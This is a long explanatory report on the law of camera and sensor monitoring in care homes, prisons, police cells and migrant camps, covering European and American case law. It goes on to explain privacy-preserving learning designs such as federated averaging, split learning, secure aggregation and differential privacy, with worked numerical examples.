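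The home tells staff, both individually (for instance when they sign their contract) and collectively, that it may install cameras in residents' rooms. It does not necessarily tell them which rooms have cameras or when, because an abusive care worker would then behave well while being filmed. This is a compromise between open and hidden filming, and the limits on time and purpose make it fairer to the innocent staff the cameras also record.

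CNIL lets a French care home film a bedroom to investigate staff but not to detect falls, whereas most providers want cameras for safety and promise not to use them to supervise staff. CNIL's distinction makes sense because a mat or a wristband can detect a fall, but neither would show a care worker slapping a resident. These other sensors need their own assessment. AP-HP's *Systèmes de suivi et d'assistance électroniques des personnes âgées ou désorientées* (2013), a notice from the Paris public hospitals, describes earlier CNIL recommendations on electronic wristbands, motion sensors and location trackers for older people.

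In November 2020, Sweden's regulator fined the social committee of Gnosjö municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) for filming a disabled resident in the bedroom of their supported housing. The maximum fine for a public body in Sweden is 10 million kronor. The committee had no legal basis for the filming, had not carried out an impact assessment and had not properly informed people about the camera. The decision does not rule out cameras in supported housing, but it shows that a municipality must justify a camera before installing it.

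### Cameras that residents install themselves

More than a dozen American states give nursing-home residents the right to install a camera. Texas passed the first such law in 2001. Many of these laws followed cases of abuse that families had caught with a hidden camera. Ohio named its law after Esther Piskor, a resident with dementia whose son had filmed care workers mistreating her.

Under the Illinois law, in force since 2016, the resident fills in a form, pays for the camera and tells the home, which may not retaliate. If a doctor finds that the resident cannot understand the decision, a representative may consent unless the resident objects. Signs at the building entrance and the room door warn everyone who enters. The home may not look at the recordings without the resident's written consent.

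A room-mate must also consent in writing and can set conditions, such as no sound recording, or having the camera switched off or blocked while they dress, bathe, see a doctor or have a visitor. If the room-mate refuses, the home must offer to move one of the two residents to another shared room. A resident who chooses a private room must pay the private rate. If the home has no space, it must reconsider the request every two weeks. A room-mate can therefore avoid being recorded by refusing, but a frail person may agree just to avoid a quarrel or a move.

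Minnesota's law, in force since 2020, is similar but adds two rules. A resident who reasonably fears retaliation may use a camera for up to 14 days without telling the home, though they still need the room-mate's consent. If a home wants to discipline a care worker over a recording, it must let the worker see the recording so that they can defend themselves. The law does not require care workers' consent, a requirement that would let an abusive worker veto the camera.

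Rules on private cameras differ between health systems. A notice for care homes from Québec's health ministry (MSSS) warns that clinical cameras may be running in common areas and bedrooms, and that residents may have installed devices in their own rooms. Visitors who read it learn that any room may have a camera, but not which rooms do. Ireland's HSE bans staff, patients and visitors from using or installing their own recording devices on its premises, and removes any it finds. The ban protects staff and room-mates, but a family that suspects abuse then has to persuade the institution to investigate itself.

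| Rules | Who may install a camera, and why | Who must agree | What the rules exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish psychiatric units | The unit, to observe a resident's health and welfare | Nobody, but the unit must tell the resident or a representative | All recording |
| Irish residential care in general | The provider, for a specific problem that milder measures cannot solve | Nobody, since consent is generally unsuitable | No absolute ban, but bedrooms need exceptional reasons |
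| French homes for older people | The home, for a limited time, after an inquiry into suspected abuse has failed | The resident | Bedroom cameras for routine safety, and filming relatives who are not under suspicion |
| Mental health services in Victoria | The service, outside bedrooms | Each party to a private activity | Surveillance in bedrooms |
| Nursing homes in Illinois and Minnesota | The resident or a representative, for any lawful reason | The resident and any room-mate | Filming a room-mate who refuses |

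European and American rules treat consent differently because the European rules address cameras that the home wants, while the American rules address cameras that the resident wants. A resident who asks for a camera faces no pressure from the home to accept it, so their consent means more than a signature on an admission form. But the American model depends on the resident having money and, in many cases, a relative who will set up the camera and watch the recordings. A resident with neither may be the one most at risk of neglect, and would be better off with a regulator who inspects the home.

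Most of these rules were written for cameras, which leaves a gap for the sensors replacing them. The Illinois law defines a monitoring device as a fixed video camera or an audio recorder, so a room-mate has no right under it to refuse a radar unit above both beds. CNIL's 2024 recommendation also concerns video. European residents can still rely on the GDPR, which covers any sensor that produces personal data, but they would have to argue about necessity case by case. A home can avoid the dispute by asking the room-mate anyway and, if they refuse, using a sensor that covers only one bed.

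## What limits apply in prisons, police cells and immigration detention?

People in a locked cell cannot leave or call an ambulance, so they depend on staff to notice when something is wrong. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, obliges the authorities to protect them, including from suicide. Detainees also keep their right to private life under Article 8. A sensor that tracks someone's breathing all night may help the authorities protect that person's life while intruding on their privacy.

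### When the authorities have to act

Under Article 2, prison staff must intervene when they know or ought to know of a real and immediate risk to a particular person, according to *Article 2 Suicide* (2025), a summary by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights. They do not have to prevent every death, but the court asks whether they did all that anyone could reasonably expect. In a Norwegian case from 2024, they had not. A man with known mental disorders killed himself two days after moving from a psychiatric hospital to an ordinary prison unit, where he no longer had extra supervision. Nobody had assessed his risk, and a pulse monitor in his cell would not have replaced that assessment.

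After Mark Keenan, a mentally ill prisoner, killed himself in segregation in 1993, the United Kingdom argued that a duty to protect people from themselves conflicts with their autonomy. The European Court of Human Rights did not accept this as a general answer. In 2001 it held that prisons can take some precautions without infringing autonomy, and that whether stricter ones are needed depends on the circumstances. It found no breach of Article 2 in Keenan's case, but it did find a breach of the ban on inhuman treatment.

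English prison rules at the time offered two levels of special watch, which were continuous observation and checks at most 15 minutes apart. If checks are 15 minutes apart and someone stops breathing at a random moment between them, staff will find them after seven and a half minutes on average. Brain damage can begin after about four minutes without oxygen, and the chance that the next check comes within that time is 4 ÷ 15, or about 27%. With half-hourly checks it is 13%. This is the best argument for a sensor in a cell, provided it works and someone responds to its alarms.

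Guards can also miss signs of danger during checks. In *Rasmussen and Others v. Denmark* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights considered the death of a prisoner with a drug addiction whom staff had moved to an observation cell because he was intoxicated. According to Van Steendam's (2026) commentary on the judgment, guards heard him snoring or saw him moving until 23:55 and found him unresponsive at 00:15. Heavy snoring can be a sign that opioids are slowing someone's breathing, so a monitor might have detected danger when a guard thought he was asleep.

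The court found no violation, because staff did not know and could not have known that his life was at immediate risk. He was often intoxicated, and he had refused to see a doctor. Van Steendam worries that this reasoning gives the least protection to the people in most danger, because their constant crisis comes to look normal.

A breathing monitor would change what staff "ought to have known". Once a screen in the guardroom shows that a prisoner is taking four breaths a minute, the prison can hardly say it had no warning. A prison that installed monitors and let staff mute them, as staff allegedly did on wards in Essex, could therefore be in a weaker legal position than one without monitors. But the duty to watch someone's condition does not depend on equipment. PILA's *ECtHR* (2026) reports a judgment against the Czech Republic over a Roma man whom police held face down for more than 11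 minutes, though they knew he was injured and severely intoxicated. The court faulted the officers for not adequately checking his vital signs, which they could have done by hand.

### Four and a half months on camera

Volkert van der Graaf was arrested on 6 May 2002 for shooting the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, nine days before a general election. Two days later, the governor of his detention centre put him under 24-hour camera observation. The governor's stated reasons were that the killing had shocked society and that staff did not yet know whether Van der Graaf was suicidal.

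Dutch complaints bodies repeatedly overturned these early orders. The rules allowed constant filming in segregation cells only if the detainee's physical or mental condition made it necessary. A psychiatrist found no mental disorder but could not rule out that Van der Graaf might make a calculated decision to kill himself. The appeals board held that this was too general, since it could be true of anyone, and that a governor could not justify filming just because nobody had ruled out the risk. It also held that no rule allowed the cameras in the ordinary remand centre he had moved to on 31 May, and that the governor's general power to give orders was not enough for such a drastic measure.

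On 5 July 2002 the Dutch justice minister changed the rules with immediate effect. Governors could now order constant filming outside segregation, including where a detainee's escape or injury might cause "great social unrest". The governor made a new order under this rule the same day. Van der Graaf went on hunger strike for ten weeks, after which the governor limited the filming to evenings and nights.

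In *Van der Graaf v. the Netherlands* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights rejected Van der Graaf's complaint about constant filming without a full judgment on the merits. It called the filming a serious interference with private life. But the new rule was public and required written reasons, and each order lapsed after two weeks unless the governor renewed it. The authorities also had an exceptional responsibility to bring him to trial alive, and his refusal to talk made it hard to judge whether he was suicidal. The Court did not consider the filming inhuman treatment, because he had not proved that it caused severe enough mental suffering.

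The decision protects detainees less than its list of safeguards suggests. The minister wrote the new rule during the dispute, and it allowed filming for the sake of public calm even if the detainee was healthy. The appeals board said the governor did not need a doctor's opinion before ordering filming on that ground. A clear rule limits governors only as far as the government that writes it wants. When the Dutch criminal court sentenced the detainee to 18 years, it counted the filming among the harsh conditions it considered in mitigation.

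### Cameras in every cell

Russia filmed prisoners in their cells under regulations that called for a camera in each cell, with no blind spots, and equipment that could store the recordings for 30 days. Three prisoners complained, and their case, *Gorlov and Others v. Russia* (2019), became the leading one. Women guards often watched the screens. One prisoner said the prison had punished his cellmates for putting up cardboard to hide the toilet, and had taken it down.

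The Russian government argued that the cameras prevented escapes, crime and suicide. However, it counted 10 escapes before the cameras were installed in 2010, 7 in 2011 and 27 in 2013. These figures do not show that the cameras prevented escapes, though they are too small to show that the cameras failed.

The European Court of Human Rights did not reach that argument. An interference with private life must first be "in accordance with the law", which requires a law that is accessible and precise enough to protect people from arbitrary decisions. Russian law allowed prisons to use video equipment but did not specify where, at what hours, for how long or on what grounds, or what should happen to the recordings. Russia's Supreme Court had confirmed that a prison needed no individual decision to film a prisoner. The European Court concluded that prisons had an unrestricted power to film anyone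 day and night, indefinitely and without review.

An individual decision gives the detainee something to challenge. Van der Graaf could ask whether the psychiatrist's report supported the governor's reasons, and at first he won, whereas a Russian prisoner could only object to cameras in general. The European Court of Human Rights also found that Russia had denied the prisoners an effective remedy, because no domestic court could weigh the need to film a particular person against that person's privacy. The prisoners received no damages.

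The same reasoning applies to short stays in police cells. In *Malai v. the Republic of Moldova* (2024), a village mayor under investigation for corruption spent two days in a police station where, according to the national ombudsperson, cameras recorded continuously in all cells. The Moldovan government produced no law or individual decision to justify this, and the court found a violation. The court's *Guide on case-law of the Convention* (2025), on prisoners' rights, adds that its principles may also apply to immigration detention and psychiatric institutions.

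| | Van der Graaf, 2004 | Gorlov, 2019 | Malai, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was filmed | One murder suspect | Every prisoner | Everyone in the station's cells |
| For how long | About four and a half months | Indefinitely | Two days |
| Individual reasons | Yes, in writing | None | None shown |
| Regular review | Every two weeks under the new rule | None | None shown |
| Outcome on private life | Complaint rejected | Violation | Violation |

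The court ruled against Russia and Moldova because of the quality of their laws, so it did not decide whether filming every cell could ever be proportionate. It also left open whether guards of the opposite sex may watch. It accepted that prisons may need to film certain areas, or certain detainees, permanently. A government that wrote a detailed rule covering everyone would still find it hard to meet the court's objection to filming every person "unconditionally".

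### "Strictly necessary" in EU law

Police and prisons follow the EU's Law Enforcement Directive instead of the GDPR for most of their data. Article 10 of the directive allows them to process health data, or biometric data used to identify someone, only where this is "strictly necessary" and safeguards are in place. They also need one of three grounds: a law that authorises the processing, the protection of someone's vital interests, or the person having obviously made the data public. The United Kingdom's version uses the same test.

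In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied the test to a Bulgarian law under which police took fingerprints, photographs and DNA samples from everyone accused of an intentional offence. It held that such systematic collection is generally incompatible with Article 10 unless the police check in each case that it is strictly necessary. Putting a heart-rate band on every prisoner would face the same difficulty. A police force could make a strong case, based on vital interests, for monitoring a detainee who arrives drunk after a blow to the head, but a much weaker one for monitoring a healthy person held overnight for shoplifting.

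The directive gives police more freedom to reuse data than the GDPR would. They may use data collected for one law-enforcement purpose for another if national law authorises it and the new use is necessary and proportionate. Data from a cell sensor installed to prevent deaths might then be used as evidence that a suspect was awake and pacing at 3 am. Detainees who fear this have a reason to hide from the sensor. A suspect's consent cannot solve the problem, because under the directive's recitals consent alone does not justify processing that the authorities impose.

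The directive does not cover everything that happens in custody. Medical care in a prison usually falls under the GDPR, and so does immigration detention when it is an administrative measure rather than a response to crime. The same breathing monitor may therefore be subject to different laws depending on whether a nurse or a custody officer uses it.

### The Council of Europe's advice on AI in prisons

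In October 2024, the Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation behind the Convention, adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) on AI in prison and probation services. Its press release, *AI in prisons and probation* (2024), says these services should use AI legitimately and proportionately, and only if it contributes to the rehabilitation of offenders. The Council accepts that AI can help with safety and security, but wants its use to be strictly necessary and to avoid harming the privacy and well-being of offenders and staff. AgenSIR's news report *Council of Europe* adds that AI should not replace staff in their daily contact with offenders.

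The condition about rehabilitation suits life-saving equipment poorly. A breathing monitor does not itself rehabilitate a prisoner, although rehabilitation depends on the prisoner surviving. Read literally, the condition would rule out such monitors, which are the least objectionable use of sensing in a cell, but might allow software that scores prisoners' behaviour for a training programme. The requirement of strict necessity is a better test for both.

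The advice about staff follows a 2003 Council of Europe recommendation that prisons treat cameras and alarms as an addition to "dynamic security", in which staff keep order by knowing prisoners and having good relationships with them. An officer who talks to a prisoner every day may notice things a pulse sensor cannot detect, such as the prisoner having given away his radio. Neither recommendation binds governments, and the 2024 text is addressed to prison and probation services, so police cells and immigration centres are outside its main scope.

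### Pulse and breathing monitors in cells

Oxehealth, the company behind the cameras in English psychiatric wards, also marketed its technology for custody, where an officer could check a sleeping detainee's pulse and breathing from the custody desk. Radar companies offer jails similar monitoring without video.

Such readings cannot replace the checks that English police already have to make. Under Code C, the official code of practice on detention, officers must visit detainees at least once an hour, and must visit and rouse anyone they suspect of being intoxicated at least every half hour. Rousing means waking the person, asking questions and seeing whether they follow simple commands. Someone with a bleed on the brain may have a normal pulse and steady breathing for some time but be impossible to wake. An officer who relies on the readings and lets them sleep could fail to notice that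 they cannot be woken.

The version RDaSH uses on its wards raises no alert when breathing or pulse stops, so a police force that bought it would still need an officer to look at the screen. Marketing a system for custody is not evidence that it saves lives there. The studies of Oxevision on wards do not show whether it would do so in police cells, which hold people for hours, many of them drunk or in withdrawal.

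In the United States, commissioners in Fulton County, Georgia, approved about $2.1 million in 2023 for roughly a thousand Talitrix wristbands to track the heart rate and location of people in the county jail in Atlanta. The purchase followed public anger over the death of Lashawn Thompson. Staff had found him dead in September 2022 in a filthy, insect-infested cell in the jail's psychiatric wing, where the danger to him was visible without a heart-rate sensor.

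There appears to be no published evaluation of whether the bands prevented deaths in Fulton County. A band measures pulse only while it touches the skin, so a detainee who takes it off produces the same missing signal as one whose heart has stopped. After repeated false alarms, staff will soon stop rushing to the cell. Locking the band on reduces this problem but makes it a restraint that the wearer cannot refuse.

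The bands also serve both medical and policing purposes. Heart rate data help detect emergencies, while location data record who spent time with whom. A county that wanted only to prevent deaths could buy bands that do not record location, so this county's choice shows that health was not its only purpose. In November 2024, after investigating the jail, the US Justice Department reported violence, inadequate medical care and unsafe, unsanitary living conditions that violated detainees' constitutional rights. Wristbands could at best alert staff to some of the harm these conditions cause.

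### Centaur and Hyperion in Greek migrant camps

Greece designed surveillance into its newer camps for asylum seekers on the Aegean islands. A system called Centaur combines cameras and drones with software that analyses movement and alerts operators. It also sends live pictures to a control room in Athens. A second system, Hyperion, controls entry and exit by checking fingerprints and cards. Hyperion is not passive, because residents have to present a finger, but it gives the ministry a reliable record of who is in the camp. Combining it with Centaur could make it easier to identify the people on screen.

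Camp residents are not serving a sentence, and many are families with children. The camps are officially reception centres, though fences, gates and limits on leaving can make them resemble detention. Safety is a real concern because fires and fights have injured residents, but most of what Centaur records is ordinary life. Few residents would risk a complaint, because the ministry that decides on their accommodation also runs the system that decides their asylum claims.

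The Greek data protection authority investigated after civil society groups and an academic raised the matter in 2022. In April 2024 it fined the migration ministry €175,000 under the GDPR. It found that the ministry's data protection impact assessments were incomplete and that the ministry had not cooperated properly with the investigation. It gave the ministry three months to comply.

The fine established that a government cannot install such systems first and work out the legal justification later. It did less for the people in the camps, because a fine on a ministry moves public money from one state account to another. The authority did not order the ministry to switch the systems off, although the GDPR gives regulators that power. A better impact assessment would also not settle the main question of whether the ministry needs to analyse everyone's movements to detect a fire, when a smoke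 detector can do so without recording anybody. The AI Act may add duties for such systems, but its migration rules apply only from December 2027.

### Why American prisoners have less protection

In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *Hudson v. Palmer* (1984) that prisoners have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their cells, so the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches does not protect the cell. Under *Turner v. Safley* (1987), courts usually uphold a prison rule that restricts a constitutional right if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest of the prison. Safety is such an interest, so a jail does not need to explain why it is monitoring one person and not another.

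Most people in American jails are awaiting trial and have not been convicted. In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the authorities may not punish such detainees but may impose restrictions that serve a legitimate purpose. Ceiling radar would easily meet that test, so a detainee in Atlanta has few arguments against the kind of blanket monitoring over which Russia lost its case at the European Court of Human Rights.

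Prisoners have somewhat more protection for their bodies than for their cells. In *Henry v. Hulett* (2020), a federal appeals court covering three Midwestern states held that the Fourth Amendment limits visual as well as physical inspections of convicted prisoners' bodies. Federal standards for preventing prison rape require institutions to let people shower, use the toilet and change without non-medical staff of the opposite sex seeing them naked, except in emergencies or during routine cell checks. Radar and Wi-Fi sensing automatically meet this rule because they don't show staff anyone's naked body.

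A wristband is easier to challenge than a ceiling sensor. In *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state carries out a search when it attaches a tracking device to someone's body without consent. But Grady had already served his sentence, and the court did not decide whether the search was reasonable. A judge applying the ruling to a jail would probably treat a wristband as a search but find it reasonable for anyone at risk. It is less certain that a judge would find it reasonable to track a healthy detainee's location around the clock.

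American law is also less demanding about protecting prisoners' lives. A convicted prisoner who sues over medical neglect must show "deliberate indifference", meaning that an official knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, it is enough that staff ought to have known. The American standard gives jails a reason not to install monitors, because a jail without them can more easily argue that nobody knew, while an alarm log is evidence that a prisoner's family can use.

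### Do rules about cameras fit sensors without pictures?

The European Convention's protection of private life extends beyond pictures. In a case about hidden police microphones in cells, the European Court of Human Rights quoted the English trial judge's remark that a man in a police cell is as entitled to privacy as a man at his own fireside. It found a violation because no statute regulated the bugging. In Gorlov, the court also relied on an earlier ruling about stored fingerprints and DNA. A radar log of when a prisoner slept, paced and used the toilet should therefore count as an interference with private life, though the court has not yet ruled on one.

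Radar would have answered the Gorlov prisoners' complaint about being watched on the toilet, and the guard's sex would have mattered much less. The objections about the prison's power would remain, because without a decision for each prisoner, a time limit and a rule on storage, it could still monitor anyone indefinitely and keep the results for any later use.

The law should set limits according to what a device stores and reveals, which a rule that mentions only cameras does not do. A government could plausibly argue that sensing without pictures is a milder interference and needs a less detailed law if the device only sends an alert when breathing stops and stores nothing. That argument is much less plausible for a device that keeps a minute-by-minute record of a person's nights, which in a cell could show drug withdrawal.

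The Dutch appeals board held that a prison governor's general powers did not cover cameras, because the intrusion was too serious to allow without an explicit rule. By the same logic, a rule that permits an "observation camera" does not authorise radar, so a prison that replaces its cameras with radar to protect privacy may be left without a legal basis for its monitoring.

Rules written for cameras can also fail to protect detainees from other sensors. England's Code C requires police to put up notices if there are video cameras in the custody area, and to refuse any request to switch the cameras off. Neither requirement mentions radar units or Wi-Fi access points, so that paragraph gives detainees no right to know about them. Data protection law still requires police to publish general information about how they use people's data.

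Notice matters more for these sensors than for cameras. The prisoners in Gorlov said that knowing about the filming made the humiliation worse, but they could go to court only because they knew about it. A detainee who doesn't know about the radar above the bed cannot ask to see the decision to use it, object to the log being stored, or tell a judge that the prison is still monitoring them long after the danger has passed.

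## Which learning architectures have been proposed to protect the people sensed?

A sensor's learning architecture largely determines what it stores and reveals, because it fixes where the recordings stay, where the model is trained and where it runs. A model can be trained in one place and run in another. For example, a care home can buy a fall detector that runs entirely inside the sensor, even though the manufacturer trained the model in a data centre on recordings of other people.

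### What leaves the room, the building and the institution

In central cloud training, sensors upload raw recordings to the manufacturer, which pools them with other customers' recordings to train one model. This lets developers inspect the data, correct labels and try out new models, but it leaves the recordings with a company the patient has never dealt with.

On-premises training keeps the recordings on the institution's own server, but a single institution rarely has enough to train a model well. At the estimated rate of one real fall per 1,000 days of monitoring, a home with 40 residents would take almost seven years to record 100 falls, while fifty such homes together would take 50 days. Federated learning and split learning are designed to provide the benefit of combined data without moving the recordings.

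On-device inference and alerts-only outputs limit what a sensor sends once the model is in use. The table shows what each arrangement sends if it works as designed.

| Arrangement | Leaves the room | Leaves the building | Leaves the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central cloud training | Raw recordings | Raw recordings | Raw recordings |
| On-premises training | Raw recordings | Nothing, if the server is on site | Nothing |
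| Federated learning between hospitals | Raw recordings | Model updates | Model updates |
| Federated learning between sensors | Model updates | Model updates | Model updates |
| Split learning between sensors | Half-processed signals and activity labels | The same | The same |
| On-device inference | Activity labels | Labels, if the care record is elsewhere | Usually nothing |
| Alerts only | Alerts | Nothing, if staff receive them locally | Nothing |

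How much federated learning protects a patient depends on where the model is trained. If each sensor trains its own copy, the raw signal never leaves the room. If each hospital trains one copy for all its patients, it still collects their recordings on its own server, and only outsiders see less. Likewise, prisons that trained a model together in this way would each keep their nighttime recordings of prisoners.

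### On-device inference and alerts

A wristband that measures acceleration along three axes 50 times a second, and stores each number in two bytes, produces

3 × 50 × 2 = 300 bytes a second

or about 26 MB a day. Suppose that a model on the wristband turns each window of 2.56 seconds into a label and stores it in one byte. The day's output is then 33,750 bytes, about 34 kB, and each window has shrunk from 768 bytes to one. Nobody can undo this, because countless different movements produce the label "walking". Someone who later obtains the log cannot search it for a tremor or recognise the wearer by their gait.

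The labels still add up to a log of the resident's nights, so on-device inference does little for someone who minds staff having one.

An alerts-only sensor discards the labels too. If it raises seven alarms in a day and each takes 20 bytes for the time, room and type of alarm, it sends 140 bytes. But a fall the software misses leaves no trace, so the manufacturer cannot learn from it and a family cannot find out later why no alarm sounded. *ZK-SenseLM* (Akgul, Eplik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial remedy for wireless sensing, a system that attaches a cryptographic proof to each logged output. The proof shows that a registered model produced the output at a registered threshold, without revealing the radio signal. An inspector could use it to check that nobody had secretly changed the alarm's settings, but not that the output was correct.

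Wi-Fi sensing can also run locally. *STAR* (2025) describes activity recognition from CSI on an edge device, a small computer close to the receiver. *FedWiLoc* (2025) calculates a person's indoor location on their own device, so the building's network never receives it. That would suit a visitor looking for a clinic, but not a patient with dementia who has wandered off, because their location is useful only if staff receive it.

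### How federated averaging works

Google introduced federated learning in 2016. Its basic method, federated averaging, works like this for a group of hospitals:

1. A coordinating server sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own labelled recordings.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters and the number of windows it trained on.
4. The server averages the parameters, sends out the result, and the next round begins.

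The average gives more weight to hospitals with more data:

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is the value of a parameter at hospital k, n_k is the number of windows that hospital used, and n is the total for all hospitals. With three hospitals and one parameter, a round might look like this:

| Hospital | Windows | Share of the total | Parameter after local training | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
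| A | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.0 | | 0.68 |

The new value, 0.68, is close to hospital A's. If C is a small geriatric unit whose patients shuffle or lean on frames, the shared model hardly reflects them, because the value that fit their recordings was 1.40. An unweighted average would give 0.90, but 1,000 windows would count as much as 6,000. Li and colleagues describe the resulting conflict of interest. A server set up to maximise average performance may treat unusual participants as noise, which leaves them little reason to stay.

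If each hospital took only one training step on all its data before each round of averaging, the result would match central training, because the central step is the same weighted average of the hospitals' steps. But that would require a huge number of rounds, so hospitals usually train for longer between rounds. Their copies of the model then drift apart, each towards its own patients, and the averaged model may not fit any hospital's patients particularly well. This problem gets worse the more the hospitals' patients differ.

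Federated learning does not always reduce the amount of data sent. One activity-recognition model tested in *Multi-Frequency Federated Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using Head-Worn Sensors* (Fenoglio, Li and colleagues, 2025) has about 14 million parameters. At the usual four bytes per parameter, each participant uploads 56 MB per round, more than twice what the wristband above records in a day. A single wearer would therefore send more data through federated learning than by uploading the recordings. If a hospital with 100 wristbands took part as a single participant, 200 rounds of updates would come to about 11 GB, compared with about 78 GB for a month of recordings.

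### Does it recognise activities as well as central training?

How federated training compares with central training depends on how much the participants differ. Fenoglio and colleagues used two sets of recordings, from 30 people wearing earbuds and 24 people wearing smart glasses, and always tested on people left out of training. Federated training reached an accuracy of 69.4% on the earbuds, against 70.0% for central training, and 85.2% on the glasses, against 84.9%.

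Recruiting more people made a bigger difference than the choice of architecture. The federated model's F1 score on the glasses rose from 75.2% when trained on two people to 86.6% when trained on eight, and the centrally trained model's rose from 77.1% to 85.2%.

De Luna, Peretti and colleagues (2026), in *FedAvg for HAR*, found a clearer loss of accuracy from federated training. They ran 200 rounds of federated averaging on accelerometer recordings from 15 volunteers with an average age of 32, treating each volunteer as a separate participant. On everyone's test data, central training reached an accuracy of 89% and federated training 81%, while models trained on one person's data reached only 30–60%. Each volunteer's recordings appeared in both the training and the test data, so all these figures are probably too high for a patient the model has never seen.

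Participants can also adapt the shared model by training it a little more on their own data. In De Luna and colleagues' experiment, this raised accuracy on a person's own recordings to over 80% but lowered it to 55–70% on the group's. A care home might accept the lower group accuracy, since it only needs the detector to work for its own residents.

Adapting a shared model to one home is riskier for events that the home has rarely or never recorded. De Luna and colleagues removed one of the eight activities from each person's data and then tested whether the models could recognise it. The shared model did better than the adapted copy for all 15 people, because further local training had made the copies lose some of what they had learned from other people's data. A home that adapts a fall detector during a year without falls could likewise make it worse at detecting them. The experiment was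 much easier than the real problem, because each activity was missing for only one or two people, whereas most care homes would have few recordings of falls or none.

Differences between sensors are even harder to handle. Fenoglio and colleagues simulated a mix of devices, some taking 40 readings a second and others taking 5 to save battery. A model that accepted both kinds of signal did better than models trained on either half of the participants alone. But they tested it with all the data in one place, so the result does not show that federated training works with mixed sensors.

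A simpler approach, reducing every recording to 5 readings a second, worked about as well. The F1 score on the glasses was 86.2%, compared with 85.8% when every device took 40 readings a second. For these activities, a hospital could collect a tenth of the data that a wristband taking 50 readings a second produces and lose almost no accuracy. The researchers expect 5 readings a second to be too few for the more varied movements of daily life. That rate would also be risky for detecting falls, because an impact may start and end between two readings.

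Newer methods change how the server averages updates. *FedMHAR* (2026) learns a trust weight for each participant and uses it both in the average and during local training. On public recordings of rehabilitation exercises and everyday actions, it beat standard federated methods and gave more stable results. Whether it would help frail patients depends on how the weights are set. If they favour participants whose updates resemble the majority's, the geriatric unit in the example would count for even less than 10%.

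### Split learning

Split learning divides the model itself. The sensor runs the first layers and a server runs the rest, which helps when the sensor is too weak to train a whole network. Ndeko, Shaon and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Split Learning for Human Activity Recognition with Differential Privacy*, combine it with federated averaging. For each batch of windows:

1. The device passes the raw signal through its own layers and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the server.
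2. The server passes them through the remaining layers, compares the output with the correct activity label and works out how its own layers should change.
3. The server sends back the corrections for the activations, and the device uses them to adjust its layers.
4. The server averages the devices' layers, as in federated averaging.

In Ndeko and colleagues' design, the raw signal stays on the device, but the device sends the correct labels to the server, which needs them to calculate the error. The server therefore receives a list of what the person was doing in each window, which is the information that on-device inference with alerts is meant to keep in the room. Other designs keep the labels on the device by placing the model's last layer there as well. In both cases, the middle of the finished model still runs on a server, so activations leave the room for as long as the monitoring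 lasts.

In tests on the public UCI recordings, the combined method was more accurate than ordinary federated learning and needed less communication time per round. It therefore suits cheap sensors, but a hospital that already has a server on the ward gains little from it.

### Secure aggregation: adding up without looking

One hospital's update could reveal something about its patients to the server that receives it. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server compute only the sum of the updates. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

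The three hospitals above contribute 0.30, 0.24 and 0.14. Suppose A and B agree on the number 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 7. In each pair, the hospital earlier in the alphabet adds the number.

- A sends 0.30 + 5 + 2 = 7.30
- B sends 0.24 − 5 + 7 = 2.24
- C sends 0.14 − 2 − 7 = −8.86

The server adds these up and gets 0.68, the correct average, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. It never receives 0.30, 0.24 or 0.14. Real protocols draw the masks from a very large range, so a masked number reveals nothing about the original.

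If hospital C's connection fails before it sends anything, the server gets 9.54 instead of 0.54, because the masks that A and B share with C no longer cancel. Practical protocols therefore have each hospital give pieces of its secrets to the others beforehand, so that a large enough group of hospitals can reconstruct the missing masks.

Secure aggregation reduces accuracy very little, but it needs several participants who do not collude. With only two hospitals, each can subtract its own contribution from the total to find the other's. The server also cannot check individual updates, so it cannot tell which hospital has a faulty sensor that is degrading the model. Secure aggregation does not hide what the finished model reveals about the people in the training data.

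### Differential privacy, clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result of a computation, however much else they know. Sivangi, Henderson and Deligianni (2025), in *Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

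P[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small probability that this limit fails. At ε = 1, one record can multiply the probability by at most e^ε, or about 2.7. If a model would emerge from training 1% of the time without Mrs Jones's recordings, it can emerge at most about 2.7% of the time with them, so an attacker who sees that model learns little about whether she took part. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, under which an ε of 1 or less counts as strong privacy.

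The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one window of movement, the guarantee protects each 2.56-second window of Mrs Jones's data separately, and she contributes 33,750 of them a day. In the worst case, the privacy budgets for all her windows add up. Protecting her as a person requires treating everything she contributed as one record, which takes much more noise.

Training meets the definition in two steps. During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers that says how the parameters should change to suit that example. The algorithm first clips any gradient g_i that is longer than a limit C:

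g̃_i = g_i · min(1, C / ‖g_i‖)

It then averages the clipped gradients over a batch of B examples and adds random noise in proportion to C:

g = (1/B) · (Σ g̃_i + N(0, σ²C²))

Suppose the clipping limit C is 1 and four examples have gradients of 0.4, −0.2, 0.6 and 5.0 for the model's only parameter. Clipping cuts the last gradient to 1.0, so the sum is 1.8 and the average is 0.45. *GraMFedDHAR* (described below) uses σ = 1.42 for ε = 0.5. With that σ, the typical noise on the average is 1.42 ÷ 4, or about 0.36, which is nearly as large as the average. With 400 examples in the batch, the noise would be under 0.004.

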